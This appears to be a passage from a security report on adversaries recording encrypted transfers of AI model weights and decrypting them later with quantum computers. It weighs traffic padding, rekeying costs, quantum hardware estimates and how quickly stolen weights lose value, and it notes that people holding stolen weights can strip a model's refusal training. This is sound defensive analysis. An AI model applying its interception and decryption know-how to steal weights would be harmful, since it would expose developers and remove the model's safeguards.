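Mixing the transfer with other traffic inside one encrypted tunnel hides the individual connections. A 2 TB burst may still stand out, so the developer can also slow the transfer down. Spread over 24 hours, it needs only 185 Mbit/s, less than 0.05% of a 400 Gbit/s link. A day's delay is tolerable for a backup but less so for a model that customers are waiting for.

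A constant-rate link hides a transfer best. The equipment fills idle time with encrypted dummy data, so the line looks equally busy all day. Some optical encryptors work this way by design. The adversary then has to record everything, which on a full 400 Gbit/s link costs $19 million a year instead of $24. A single pair of fibres can carry dozens of such channels, and recording fifty of them would cost about $960 million a year. A state could still pay that, but probably not for many links at once.

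Blanco-Romero and colleagues are sceptical of padding as a defence, because the defender pays for the bandwidth to send every dummy byte, while the adversary can store it cheaply. Their objection is convincing when a provider bills traffic by volume, but weaker when the developer leases a fibre and has already paid for the idle capacity.

### What an incomplete recording is worth

The opening handshake is the most valuable part of the recording and also the smallest. In Blanco-Romero and colleagues' tests, it took about 2,160 bytes in TLS 1.3 and at least 5,100 in SSH. Both protocols mix a hash of the handshake into the encryption keys, so one wrong byte in the recorded handshake produces useless keys. An attacker who starts recording a minute late may therefore be unable to decrypt anything. With SSH, the recording must also include every later rekeying exchange, because missing one makes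 everything after it unreadable.

Gaps in the file itself do much less damage. TLS encrypts data in records of up to 16 KB, and an attacker with the session keys can decrypt each record separately if they can work out its position in the sequence. TCP, the protocol that carries most large transfers, numbers the bytes, so the attacker knows where each gap is and how long it is. A missing packet of 1,400 bytes removes about 700 weights. If the tap misses 0.1% of the packets, the attacker lacks one billion of the trillion weights.

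A model would probably still work after losses on that scale if they were scattered. Engineers often set a large share of a trained model's weights to zero to reduce the computation it needs, with little loss of quality. But they choose those weights carefully, whereas a faulty tap drops weights at random and could lose some very important ones. The thief could repair some of the damage with further training.

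Losing a whole stream is worse. If the developer splits the file evenly across 20 connections and the adversary misses one, the recording will lack 50 billion weights, perhaps including entire layers. The adversary's best remedy is to record a second transfer. The developer may send the same finished weights to several sites, and a checkpoint from slightly earlier in training has similar values in the same places. Compression would make gaps more serious, because one missing piece can make the rest of its compressed block unreadable.

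### Is there evidence that anyone has recorded weights?

No public evidence shows that anyone has harvested a transfer of model weights. The documented cases show that states can reach the right kinds of network and have copied traffic there. In MUSCULAR they copied data they could read at once, and in the Salt Typhoon advisory's case study they were looking for passwords. Mothukuri and Parizi call the rerouting incidents "consistent with" HNDL, but the incidents are also consistent with a typing error in a router's configuration.

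Official warnings are a separate kind of evidence. The joint guidance uses only the word "may", which Mothukuri and Parizi attribute to secrecy about what the agencies know. That is possible, but officials would also write "may" if they were inferring adversaries' intent from their capability. The NSA, which is well placed to know, made a firmer statement in December 2026 but published no proof with it.

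The lack of a known case is only weakly reassuring, because a passive tap leaves no trace for the victim to find. The public learned of MUSCULAR only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about it.

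## When could a quantum computer open a recorded transfer, and what would each key cost?

As of late 2026, no machine can break the key exchange in a recorded transfer. Estimates of what such a machine would need have fallen a long way since 2019, but estimates of how long it would take to break one elliptic-curve key still range from 18 minutes to three years. Opening a recording would take that time multiplied by the number of separate key exchanges in it.

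### Qubits, error correction and Toffoli gates

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. A physical qubit is the actual device, such as a small superconducting circuit, a charged atom (an ion) or a neutral atom that a laser holds in place. Physical qubits are error-prone. Most of the estimates below assume that about one operation in a thousand fails, but breaking a key takes tens of millions of operations in a row.

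Error correction deals with this by spreading one piece of quantum information over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly measures the group for signs of error and corrects any errors it finds. The group then behaves like a single, much more reliable qubit, called a logical qubit.

The surface code, the best-understood scheme, arranges physical qubits on a flat grid where they interact only with their neighbours. A surface code of distance d uses 2d² − 1 physical qubits per logical qubit (Webster, Berent and colleagues, *The Pinnacle Architecture*, 2026). A larger distance gives better protection but takes more qubits, with 1,249 needed at distance 25. Newer schemes called qLDPC codes also connect qubits that are far apart, which lets them pack many logical qubits into one block. They typically need about ten physical qubits per logical qubit, and sometimes only two, according to Physics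 World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and quantum circuits for arithmetic use many of them. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes these gates as resource-intensive. An error-corrected machine has to prepare special "magic states" for each one.

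### Estimates of the machine required

Researchers at Google have produced three estimates that are easy to compare because they all assume a flat grid of superconducting qubits, a 0.1% error rate and one round of error checks every microsecond. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduces this to under a million qubits running for less than a week. Most of the saving came from approximate arithmetic, denser storage of idle logical qubits and a more efficient way to make magic states.

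*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, published in March 2026 by Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, most of them at Google, describes two circuits for breaking 256-bit elliptic-curve keys. One uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,450 and 70 million. Either would fit on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. The paper allows 10 microseconds per Toffoli gate for the control electronics to read a measurement and choose the next step, then adds 50%. At the resulting 15 microseconds per gate, the 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and the 90 million about 23.

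Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers. Instead, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. The proof covers the size of the circuit's main step, which a program tested on 9,000 random inputs, but not the estimate of physical qubits.

Other groups reach lower qubit counts by assuming more capable hardware. Webster and colleagues, at the Sydney company Iceberg Quantum, estimate that fewer than 100,000 qubits could break RSA-2048 in about a month using qLDPC codes. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), Cain, Xu and colleagues at the start-up Oratomic propose using neutral atoms, which lasers can move so that distant qubits can interact. Their smallest design would take three years to break a 256-bit curve, according to Physics World.

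*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) comes mostly from researchers at the French company Alice & Bob, with co-authors at Inria and several universities. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that strongly suppresses bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, so the error-correcting code mainly has to correct the other kind. The team worked out the RSA design in detail and reused its parts for the elliptic-curve figure, which is therefore a rough upper bound.

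| Estimate | Hardware | Key | Physical qubits | Runtime | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Superconducting grid | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% error rate across the whole machine |
| Gidney | Superconducting grid | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting grid | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Same |
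| Webster and colleagues | Superconducting, long-range links | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Links between distant qubits; fast decoding of qLDPC codes |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest | Neutral atoms | 256-bit curve | About 10,000 | About 3 years | Error checks every millisecond |
| Cain and colleagues, faster | Neutral atoms | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Same, plus many logical operations in parallel |
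| Cain and colleagues, faster | Neutral atoms | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Same |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | About 100 years between bit flips in a qubit |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | 1 hour | Same |

The lower qubit counts depend on capabilities nobody has demonstrated. Babbush and colleagues object that the Iceberg design links each qubit to ten others, which a flat chip can't do, and uses codes that still lack efficient decoders (the software that works out which errors occurred). They consider a simpler grid of half a million qubits more feasible, although Google, where Babbush works, builds grid machines and so has a stake in that conclusion.

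Even for a much smaller test problem, Pappalardo and colleagues need cat qubits to go two months between bit flips, which is far longer than anyone has measured. They estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 45,000 cat qubits instead of 22,593 if a bit flip occurred about once an hour.

Estimates for neutral atoms vary the most. Webster and colleagues calculate that breaking RSA-2048 in a month would take 9.5 million atoms. With the same hardware error rate and speed, the Oratomic design takes about three times as long but uses 93 times fewer atoms. Maria Violaris, a physicist at Oxford Quantum Circuits, told Physics World that Oratomic's small, slow design mostly combines abilities that laboratories have shown separately, while its faster design relies on more speculative assumptions. The 10-day figure therefore deserves less trust than the three-year one.

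### Why elliptic curves would fall before RSA

Elliptic curves are harder than RSA for an ordinary computer to break at a given key length, so they can use much shorter keys. A 256-bit curve is at least as strong as 2048-bit RSA against such a computer. Shor's algorithm removes this advantage because the work it requires depends mainly on the length of the numbers involved, and arithmetic on 256-bit numbers takes far fewer gates than arithmetic on 2048-bit numbers.

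Breaking an elliptic-curve key instead of an RSA-2048 key mainly saves time. Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048 uses 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. The estimate by Babbush and colleagues for a curve uses about as many logical qubits but only 70 to 90 million Toffoli gates. A shorter computation also has fewer chances to fail, so each logical qubit needs less protection from errors. The cat-qubit design uses more physical qubits for the curve than for RSA, but finishes in an hour instead of three days.

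Shaw argues in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that the usual focus on RSA-2048 for estimating when the threat will arrive now looks "materially misguided". This matters for weight transfers because TLS 1.3 has no RSA key exchange and most of its connections use elliptic curves. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that more than 93% of connections use TLS 1.3, though this describes the public web and not private links between data centres.

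Most of the elliptic-curve estimates are for secp256k1, the curve that Bitcoin uses, whereas TLS and SSH normally use Curve25519 or P-256. This should make little difference to the main figures, because Babbush and colleagues expect similar runtimes for similar curves, and Cain and colleagues give theirs for P-256.

### The best machines in late 2026

*Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, reports that the best machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, while different machines hold the record for logical qubits, at most about 100. Those logical qubits vary greatly in how well the error-correcting code protects them.

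Helios, a trapped-ion computer from the company Quantinuum, holds the record for reliability. Live Science's *A new record in quantum error correction* reports that in October 2026 its logical memory had about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds of error checking, compared with 772 for Google's Willow chip. Computing with information is harder than storing it, and a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026). The best-protected logical qubits took 37 physical qubits each, so Helios, which has 98, has room for two.

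In *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?*, Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable a codebreaking machine must be by multiplying its number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates. The error rate per qubit per gate must be well below one divided by that product. For 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates, the limit is less than one error in 100 billion. The memory error rate on Helios is about 500,000 times too high, and the real gap is wider because a Toffoli gate takes many rounds of error checking.

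Errors on Helios fell by a factor of 12 each time the code distance increased. According to The Vanguard USA, Quantinuum extrapolates from this that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion. At the same ratio, 1,200 logical qubits would need 360,000 physical ones, not counting any used to prepare magic states. Quantinuum (2026) expects to have its first universal fault-tolerant computer, Apollo, by 2029, but a fault-tolerant computer can still be much too small to break keys.

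IBM has run longer computations with weaker error protection. In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced an experiment on 70 logical qubits with 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, which are simpler than Toffoli gates but also consume magic states. Cain and colleagues count at least four T-type magic states for each Toffoli gate, so the circuit with 70 million Toffoli gates would need at least 280 million, about 600,000 times as many as IBM used.

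Neutral-atom machines seem closest to having enough qubits, since one laboratory has trapped 6,100 atoms and Oratomic's smallest design needs about 10,000. But that array hasn't computed anything. Cain and colleagues report fault-tolerant processing on up to 500 atoms, with each round of error checks taking several milliseconds rather than the one millisecond they assume.

In September 2026, the company Infleqtion entangled 30 logical qubits made from 80 atoms, according to Asianet Newsable's *INFQ Stock Surges After Infleqtion Solves Key Technical Hurdle* (2026). That is fewer than three atoms per logical qubit, which can provide only light protection against errors.

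### When experts expect one

Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance of a CRQC at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15. Each expert chose a range instead of a single figure, so the lower number averages the low ends of those ranges and the higher number averages the high ends. The 10-year estimate was 19–34% in the previous edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*.

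This is the latest edition, but it may already be out of date. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025: Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026), a commentary on the survey, dates the survey to 9 March 2026. The Google and Oratomic estimates appeared three weeks later, and the cat-qubit estimate later still. The experts could not have considered those papers, although some may have expected such progress.

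Better algorithms have already reduced the number of gates needed. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older design for P-256 needed 2,330 logical qubits and 126 billion Toffoli gates. The Google circuit uses 90 million gates, 1,400 times fewer. By November 2026, Guang and colleagues were comparing their work with a newer design by Häner and colleagues that needs 39.3 million gates and 1,457 logical qubits.

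AI may speed this up. Researchers at Harvard, Anthropic and the quantum company QuEra had language models redesign fault-tolerant circuits for eight tasks, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*. The circuits' combined use of qubits and time fell by a factor of between four and more than 9,100. Gains on circuits that experts have optimised for decades, such as those for Shor's algorithm, would probably be smaller.

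Sceptics can fairly reply that a more efficient algorithm does not produce the hardware needed to run it. Several of the lowest estimates require fewer but better qubits, which may be no easier to make. Steven Flammia, a physicist at Virginia Tech, called the Helios result impressive but said it remains to be seen whether error rates stay as low in more complex operations, The Vanguard USA reports. *Quantum Horizon* treats even 2035 as an optimistic date. Every estimate in the table also has authors who work for a company with a commercial interest in the hardware or design described.

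These objections make a CRQC before 2030 look unlikely. They are weaker against the survey's longer horizons, because a few engineering breakthroughs could produce a jump of the required size. According to Physics World, Google's researchers warn against expecting gradual, predictable progress, because progress depends on overcoming barriers to scaling. Such a barrier could delay a machine for years, but outsiders might get little warning once someone overcomes it.

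### The cost of opening one transfer

Blanco-Romero and colleagues express the quantum machine time needed to decrypt a recorded session as E × T, where E is the number of keys the adversary must recover and T is the machine time per key. If the sender and receiver run a fresh key exchange after every R bytes, a transfer of P bytes uses P/R keys, rounded up.

An attacker has to break only one key to decrypt a 2 TB transfer sent over a single TLS 1.3 connection, because KeyUpdate adds no new secrets. If the transfer used a new key exchange for every gigabyte, the attacker would have to break 2,000 keys, which would take 2,000 hours, or 83 days, at one hour per key. One gigabyte is a realistic interval, since the SSH specification recommends changing keys at least that often.

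Blanco-Romero and colleagues assumed that each key would take hours to days, but they used the older gate count of more than 100 billion. The table applies the newer estimates to three ways of sending the file, assuming one machine handling one key at a time.

| Time per key | One TLS 1.3 connection (1 key) | 20 separate TLS connections (20 keys) | SSH, rekeyed every gigabyte (2,000 keys) |
|---|---|---|---|
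| 18 minutes (superconducting grid) | 18 minutes | 6 hours | 25 days |
| 1 hour (cat qubits) | 1 hour | 20 hours | 83 days |
| 10 days (26,000 atoms) | 10 days | 200 days | 55 years |
| 3 years (10,000 atoms) | 3 years | 60 years | 6,000 years |

Nobody knows what an hour on such a machine would cost. If a state spent $1 billion to build one and run it continuously for ten years, each hour would cost about $11,400. At an hour per key, decrypting the single-connection transfer would cost $11,400 and decrypting the rekeyed one about $23 million. A state that badly wanted the weights could pay either amount, so rekeying every gigabyte is a serious obstacle only if the first machines are slow.

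More frequent rekeying raises the cost further, but it also slows the transfer. SSH stops sending data during each new exchange, which takes at least one round trip between the two sites. If a round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the waiting adds up as follows:

- rekeying every gigabyte adds 20 seconds and requires 2,000 keys
- rekeying every 10 MB adds 33 minutes and requires 200,000 keys, or 23 years at an hour each
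- rekeying every 127 KB adds about 44 hours and requires 16 million keys, or 1,800 years at an hour each

Blanco-Romero and colleagues measured the last interval with SSH's limit set to 64 KB, the lowest they tested. Ten megabytes looks like a better compromise for weights, although a post-quantum key exchange would make the calculation unnecessary.

Rekeying protects weights better than it protects passwords. An adversary who wants a password from the first few kilobytes of a session needs only the first key, however often the keys change later. Running a stolen model requires nearly the whole file, and so nearly all the keys. The first key is still useful because it lets the adversary check whether a recording contains weights. An adversary with a hundred candidate recordings can break the first key of each and drop the ones that turn out to be backups.

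An adversary has to break an SSH session's key exchanges in sequence, so ten machines can't divide the work by taking 200 keys each. They can work together on one key at a time, though. Babbush and colleagues give an example in which 11 machines that have already done the preparatory half of the computation speed up the rest by a factor of 6.5.

The keys for separate TLS connections can be recovered in any order, because all their public values are visible in the recording. The adversary can divide the keys among several machines or recover several in one run. In a design by Litinski, which Babbush and colleagues cite, sharing work between keys in one run reduces the computation from about 200 million Toffoli gates per key to 50 million. E × T can therefore overstate the computation needed to decrypt a transfer split across many connections.

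An early machine might also be too unreliable to finish a full computation. Guang and colleagues show how to recover one key on secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, from 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. By their measure, qubits multiplied by gates, the largest run is 3.87 times smaller than the run in Häner's design, but the total work is almost nine times greater. At 15 microseconds per gate, one key would take about five hours. Part of the gain comes from symmetries of secp256k1 that Curve25519 and P-256 lack.

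Breaking a key on a larger curve also takes more qubits. The Google circuits need about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of key length, so the 384-bit curve P-384 would take roughly 1,730. A first machine with just enough qubits for 256-bit curves could not run that circuit.

The formula gives a very different result for the long-term RSA keys behind some TLS 1.2 sessions and stored files, because E is 1 for everything that relied on the same key. Under Gidney's estimate, a week of machine time could decrypt a year of transfers that shared one key.

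### What the owner of an early machine would do first

A machine that takes 18 minutes per key could recover about 29,000 keys in a year of continuous running. One that takes an hour per key could recover about 8,800, and one that takes 10 days could recover only 36, so its owner would have to choose targets carefully.

Bitcoin would tempt a criminal or a state short of money. More than 1.7 million bitcoin sit in an old type of address that exposes the public key, and Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million dormant bitcoin are at risk in total, worth tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Many of the oldest coins are mining rewards of 50 bitcoin, each with its own key. If the 2.3 million coins were worth $100 billion, a key to 50 of them would yield about $2.2 million, far more than the $11,400 of machine time in the example above. But the price would probably fall once the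 thefts began, and every theft would appear on a public ledger.

An intelligence agency would have good reason to avoid that publicity, because rivals who learned that the machine existed would hurry to replace their remaining vulnerable systems. The agency would more likely start with recorded diplomatic and military traffic, which it could read without anyone noticing.

An agency with a quantum computer could also use it against live systems. Babbush and colleagues point out that elliptic-curve keys protect software updates and administrators' SSH access to cloud servers. If a developer still relied on such a key for logins, an agency that recovered it could log in and copy the newest model, which would be worth more than one from an old recording. The agency would risk detection, and the attack would fail if the developer had already switched to post-quantum login keys.

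Commercial owners of a quantum computer would have customers besides codebreakers. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that many researchers expect substantial benefits in chemistry and materials science. But it lists factoring and discrete logarithms among the problems with concrete cases where a quantum computer should outperform an ordinary one, and places calculating a molecule's lowest energy in a less mature group. Codebreaking may therefore be one of the first jobs that a quantum computer can do better than an ordinary computer.

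A recorded weight transfer would compete with all of these uses for machine time. If it went over a single TLS connection, it would need only one of the 36 keys that even the 10-day machine could break in a year. A transfer rekeyed every gigabyte would occupy that machine for 55 years, so its owner would almost certainly use it for something else.

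## How fast do frontier weights lose their value to a thief?

An adversary who decrypts a recorded transfer gets a model as old as the recording. Its value by then depends on what they want from it. Stolen weights offer a thief at least six things:

- the use of a leading model
- a saving on the cost of training one
- dangerous abilities without the developer's safeguards
- clues to how the developer designed and trained the model
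- private data that the model memorised during training
- a way to find weaknesses that its successors may share

Researchers have measured how quickly other developers catch up with a leading model and how quickly the cost of matching it falls. How long most of the other items on the list stay valuable to a thief is a matter of judgement.

### How long a model stays in front

A leading model rarely stays the best for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its May 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the highest score for 56 days after its release in December 2025. GPT-5.3 Codex then led for 14 days, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14 and GPT-5.4 Pro for 49, until GPT-5.5 Pro overtook it in April 2026. GPT-4 has led for longer than any other model, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

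These changes of leader matter little to a thief. Each new leader was less than two points ahead of the last, which is within the margin of error, and a model that has just dropped to second place is still very useful. The release of an equally good model that anyone can download for free matters more.

### The open-weight lag

Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps its weights secret and only lets customers send requests. The open-weight lag is the time from a given date until an open-weight model matches the best closed model of that date.

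Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three in an earlier edition that covered January 2023 to October 2025.

This test is generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the lag rose to six months. For example, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by central estimates Kimi was at least five months behind.

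The gap in scores, which averaged 8 points, also suggests a lag of more than four months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by about the same amount, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied hacking ability in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On long simulated attacks against a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

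AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also finds a four-month lag in hacking, but puts the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and matches GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. The lag for this one model therefore ranges from about three to seven months, depending on the test.

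Developers' own tests can understate how far open-weight models trail the frontier. DeepSeek's results put its V4 Pro model about two months behind, but CAISI, which also used non-public benchmarks, found a lag of about eight months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI suggests the reason may be that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public tests. The LessWrong post also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of the open model.

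More recent estimates are in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its studies, lists a lag of 6–7 months in hacking as of October 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models. Mozilla based it on data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks that models can complete.

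The newest figures come from a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. He measures how far an open model lags behind closed models on the day its weights are released, when the lag is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. By 3 December 2026 it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind, and a newer closed model had moved further ahead.

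| Estimate | What it compares | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 4 months; 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
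| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | One fixed index, on release day | Mostly 2–6 months |

In 2026, open models seem to lag closed ones by about four to eight months. The lag has been longer in the past. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

### Why a free equal limits what the thief gains

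Suppose an adversary recorded a new model's encrypted weights in January and could decrypt them at once. Until about the summer, they would have a model that nobody outside the developer could otherwise run privately. After that, they could download a model of similar general ability, along with instructions and software for running it, so the stolen copy would add little even though it still worked as well as before. RAND makes the related point that a developer that publishes its own model no longer has any reason to protect individual copies.

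A thief's saving on training costs also mostly disappears once anyone can download an equally good open model for free. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

If no such model existed, the saving would shrink more slowly. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If the cost of computing power stayed the same, training a model that originally cost C would cost C × 2^(−t/8) after t months. For GPT-4's $78 million, that gives:

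- $39 million after eight months
- about $10 million after two years
- about $1.2 million after four years

These figures extend a historical average, and they apply only to developers who know the improved methods. They also leave out the research done before a final training run. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for the final run of its V3 model, but analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the company spent about $1.6 billion on servers. A thief with no open alternative would therefore save much more than the cost of one run.

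The price of using a model has also fallen quickly. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports Mozilla's finding that the price of GPT-4-quality output fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in three years. A thief with GPT-4's weights would still have to pay for chips and electricity to run the model, and might spend more than it would cost to buy output of the same quality.

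### Where a free equal may not be enough

Two models can be equal on average and still differ greatly on particular tasks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 came within a few points of the leading closed models in mathematics. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A stolen copy would therefore keep its value to a thief who mainly wanted it for programming for longer than the average lag suggests.

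The published lags also leave out models that developers keep to themselves. Epoch AI notes that leading companies don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. A recorded transfer between two of a developer's own sites could contain such a model. If the developer had used it internally for six months before outsiders saw anything similar, those months would add to the time it stayed useful to a thief.

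#### Dangerous abilities

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests, block some of them and ban users, but none of these controls would apply to a stolen copy. The developer may also have trained the model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse such training easily. Open-weight models have the same weaknesses, so a thief's advantage lasts only until an open model has the same dangerous abilities.

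Open models could take longer than usual to catch up after a sudden jump. AISI says that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both in April 2026, brought some of the largest increases in hacking ability it has seen. It also says that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will match them. CAISI gave models known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and scored how far they got in turning each flaw into an attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and GLM-5.2, an open model, scored 21%. Kimi K3, a later open model, did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

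An open-weight developer may also hold an ability back deliberately. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro. By the company's figures, the released model solves 81% of the problems in a difficult hacking test, and an unrestricted version solves 90.5%. This loss is modest, and an adversary with suitable data could probably recover part of it with further training. If every open-weight developer kept dangerous biological knowledge out of its models, a stolen model that had this knowledge could keep its value for much longer.

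Hacking ability also loses value as defenders improve. By the time someone decrypts an old model, newer ones will probably have found many of the flaws it could find, and software companies will have fixed them. Biological knowledge loses value more slowly, because the human body can't be patched like software. If an old model could help someone make a biological weapon, it could still do so years later.

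#### Specialised models

Some models are capable because they were trained on data that few others have, such as a drug company's trial results or an intelligence agency's satellite images. A better general-purpose model may never learn what is in that data. The lags above are weak evidence about such models, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to any other ability. A stolen specialised model could stay useful for years, until someone else gathers similar data or the subject changes.

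#### Thieves without the hardware

A criminal who steals a frontier model may have no way to run it. For example, the open-weight Kimi K3 is about 1.56 TB, according to Tom's Hardware, and the set-up Mozilla describes for it uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the top of the index Mozilla used.

A thief could keep the file until hardware became cheaper, but smaller models would improve in the meantime. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. A thief with little hardware would therefore probably find the file out of date before they could run it. An adversary who can afford a quantum computer can also afford 64 AI chips, so they would not need to wait for cheaper hardware.

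### Clues to design and training methods

Weights also contain evidence of how the developer built the model. RAND says an attacker might infer the architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) from the structure of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that access to weights can reveal some algorithmic innovations. The shapes of the stored tables show how large each layer is and often how the model splits up its computation. A full training checkpoint may also show which optimiser the developer used and the precision of the stored numbers.

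The file shows much less about the process that produced those numbers. It contains no list of the training data, no description of how engineers filtered it and no record of the experiments that failed. A thief who wanted this information would do better to steal documents and code or recruit an employee.

A good method can be worth more than any single model because its owner can apply it to every later one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned of it before publication could have improved every language model they trained from then on. The method alone would not have given them a working model, and they would still have needed the chips, data and engineers to train one.

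How long such a secret stays valuable depends on when others discover or replace it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. This is a qualitative judgement, and they do not measure the damage from particular thefts. They also describe how easily methods leak through casual conversations and conference talks. A major design secret visible in today's weights therefore seems unlikely to still be unknown in ten years.

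The method may stay in use much longer than that. The transformer, published in 2017, is still the architecture behind most current language models, but because it is public, nobody needs to steal weights to learn how it works.

### Private data in the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and it can store some passages word for word. Text that appears many times in the training data is most likely to be stored this way. Someone with the weights can enter the beginning of a document and see whether the model completes it. They can also measure how probable the model finds a guessed phone number or password compared with similar strings. The developer can't limit or detect these attempts.

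Most of the training data a thief extracts from a general-purpose model will not be secret. RAND notes that training data often comes from public sources or commercial suppliers. The risk is greater if the developer trained on customers' conversations or its own source code, or if a hospital adapted the model with patient records. A single unusual record is harder to extract than a passage repeated a thousand times, and the thief may be unable to tell a real record from one the model made up.

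A better open model doesn't reduce the value of the data a stolen model has memorised. Some of that data expires, as a password does when its owner changes it, but a medical history can remain sensitive for the rest of the patient's life. Memorised data is therefore the part of a stolen model most likely to matter after several decades, although it usually accounts for only a small part of the file's total value. An adversary interested in particular people would probably learn more by recording the original documents as they crossed a network.

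### Help in attacking later models

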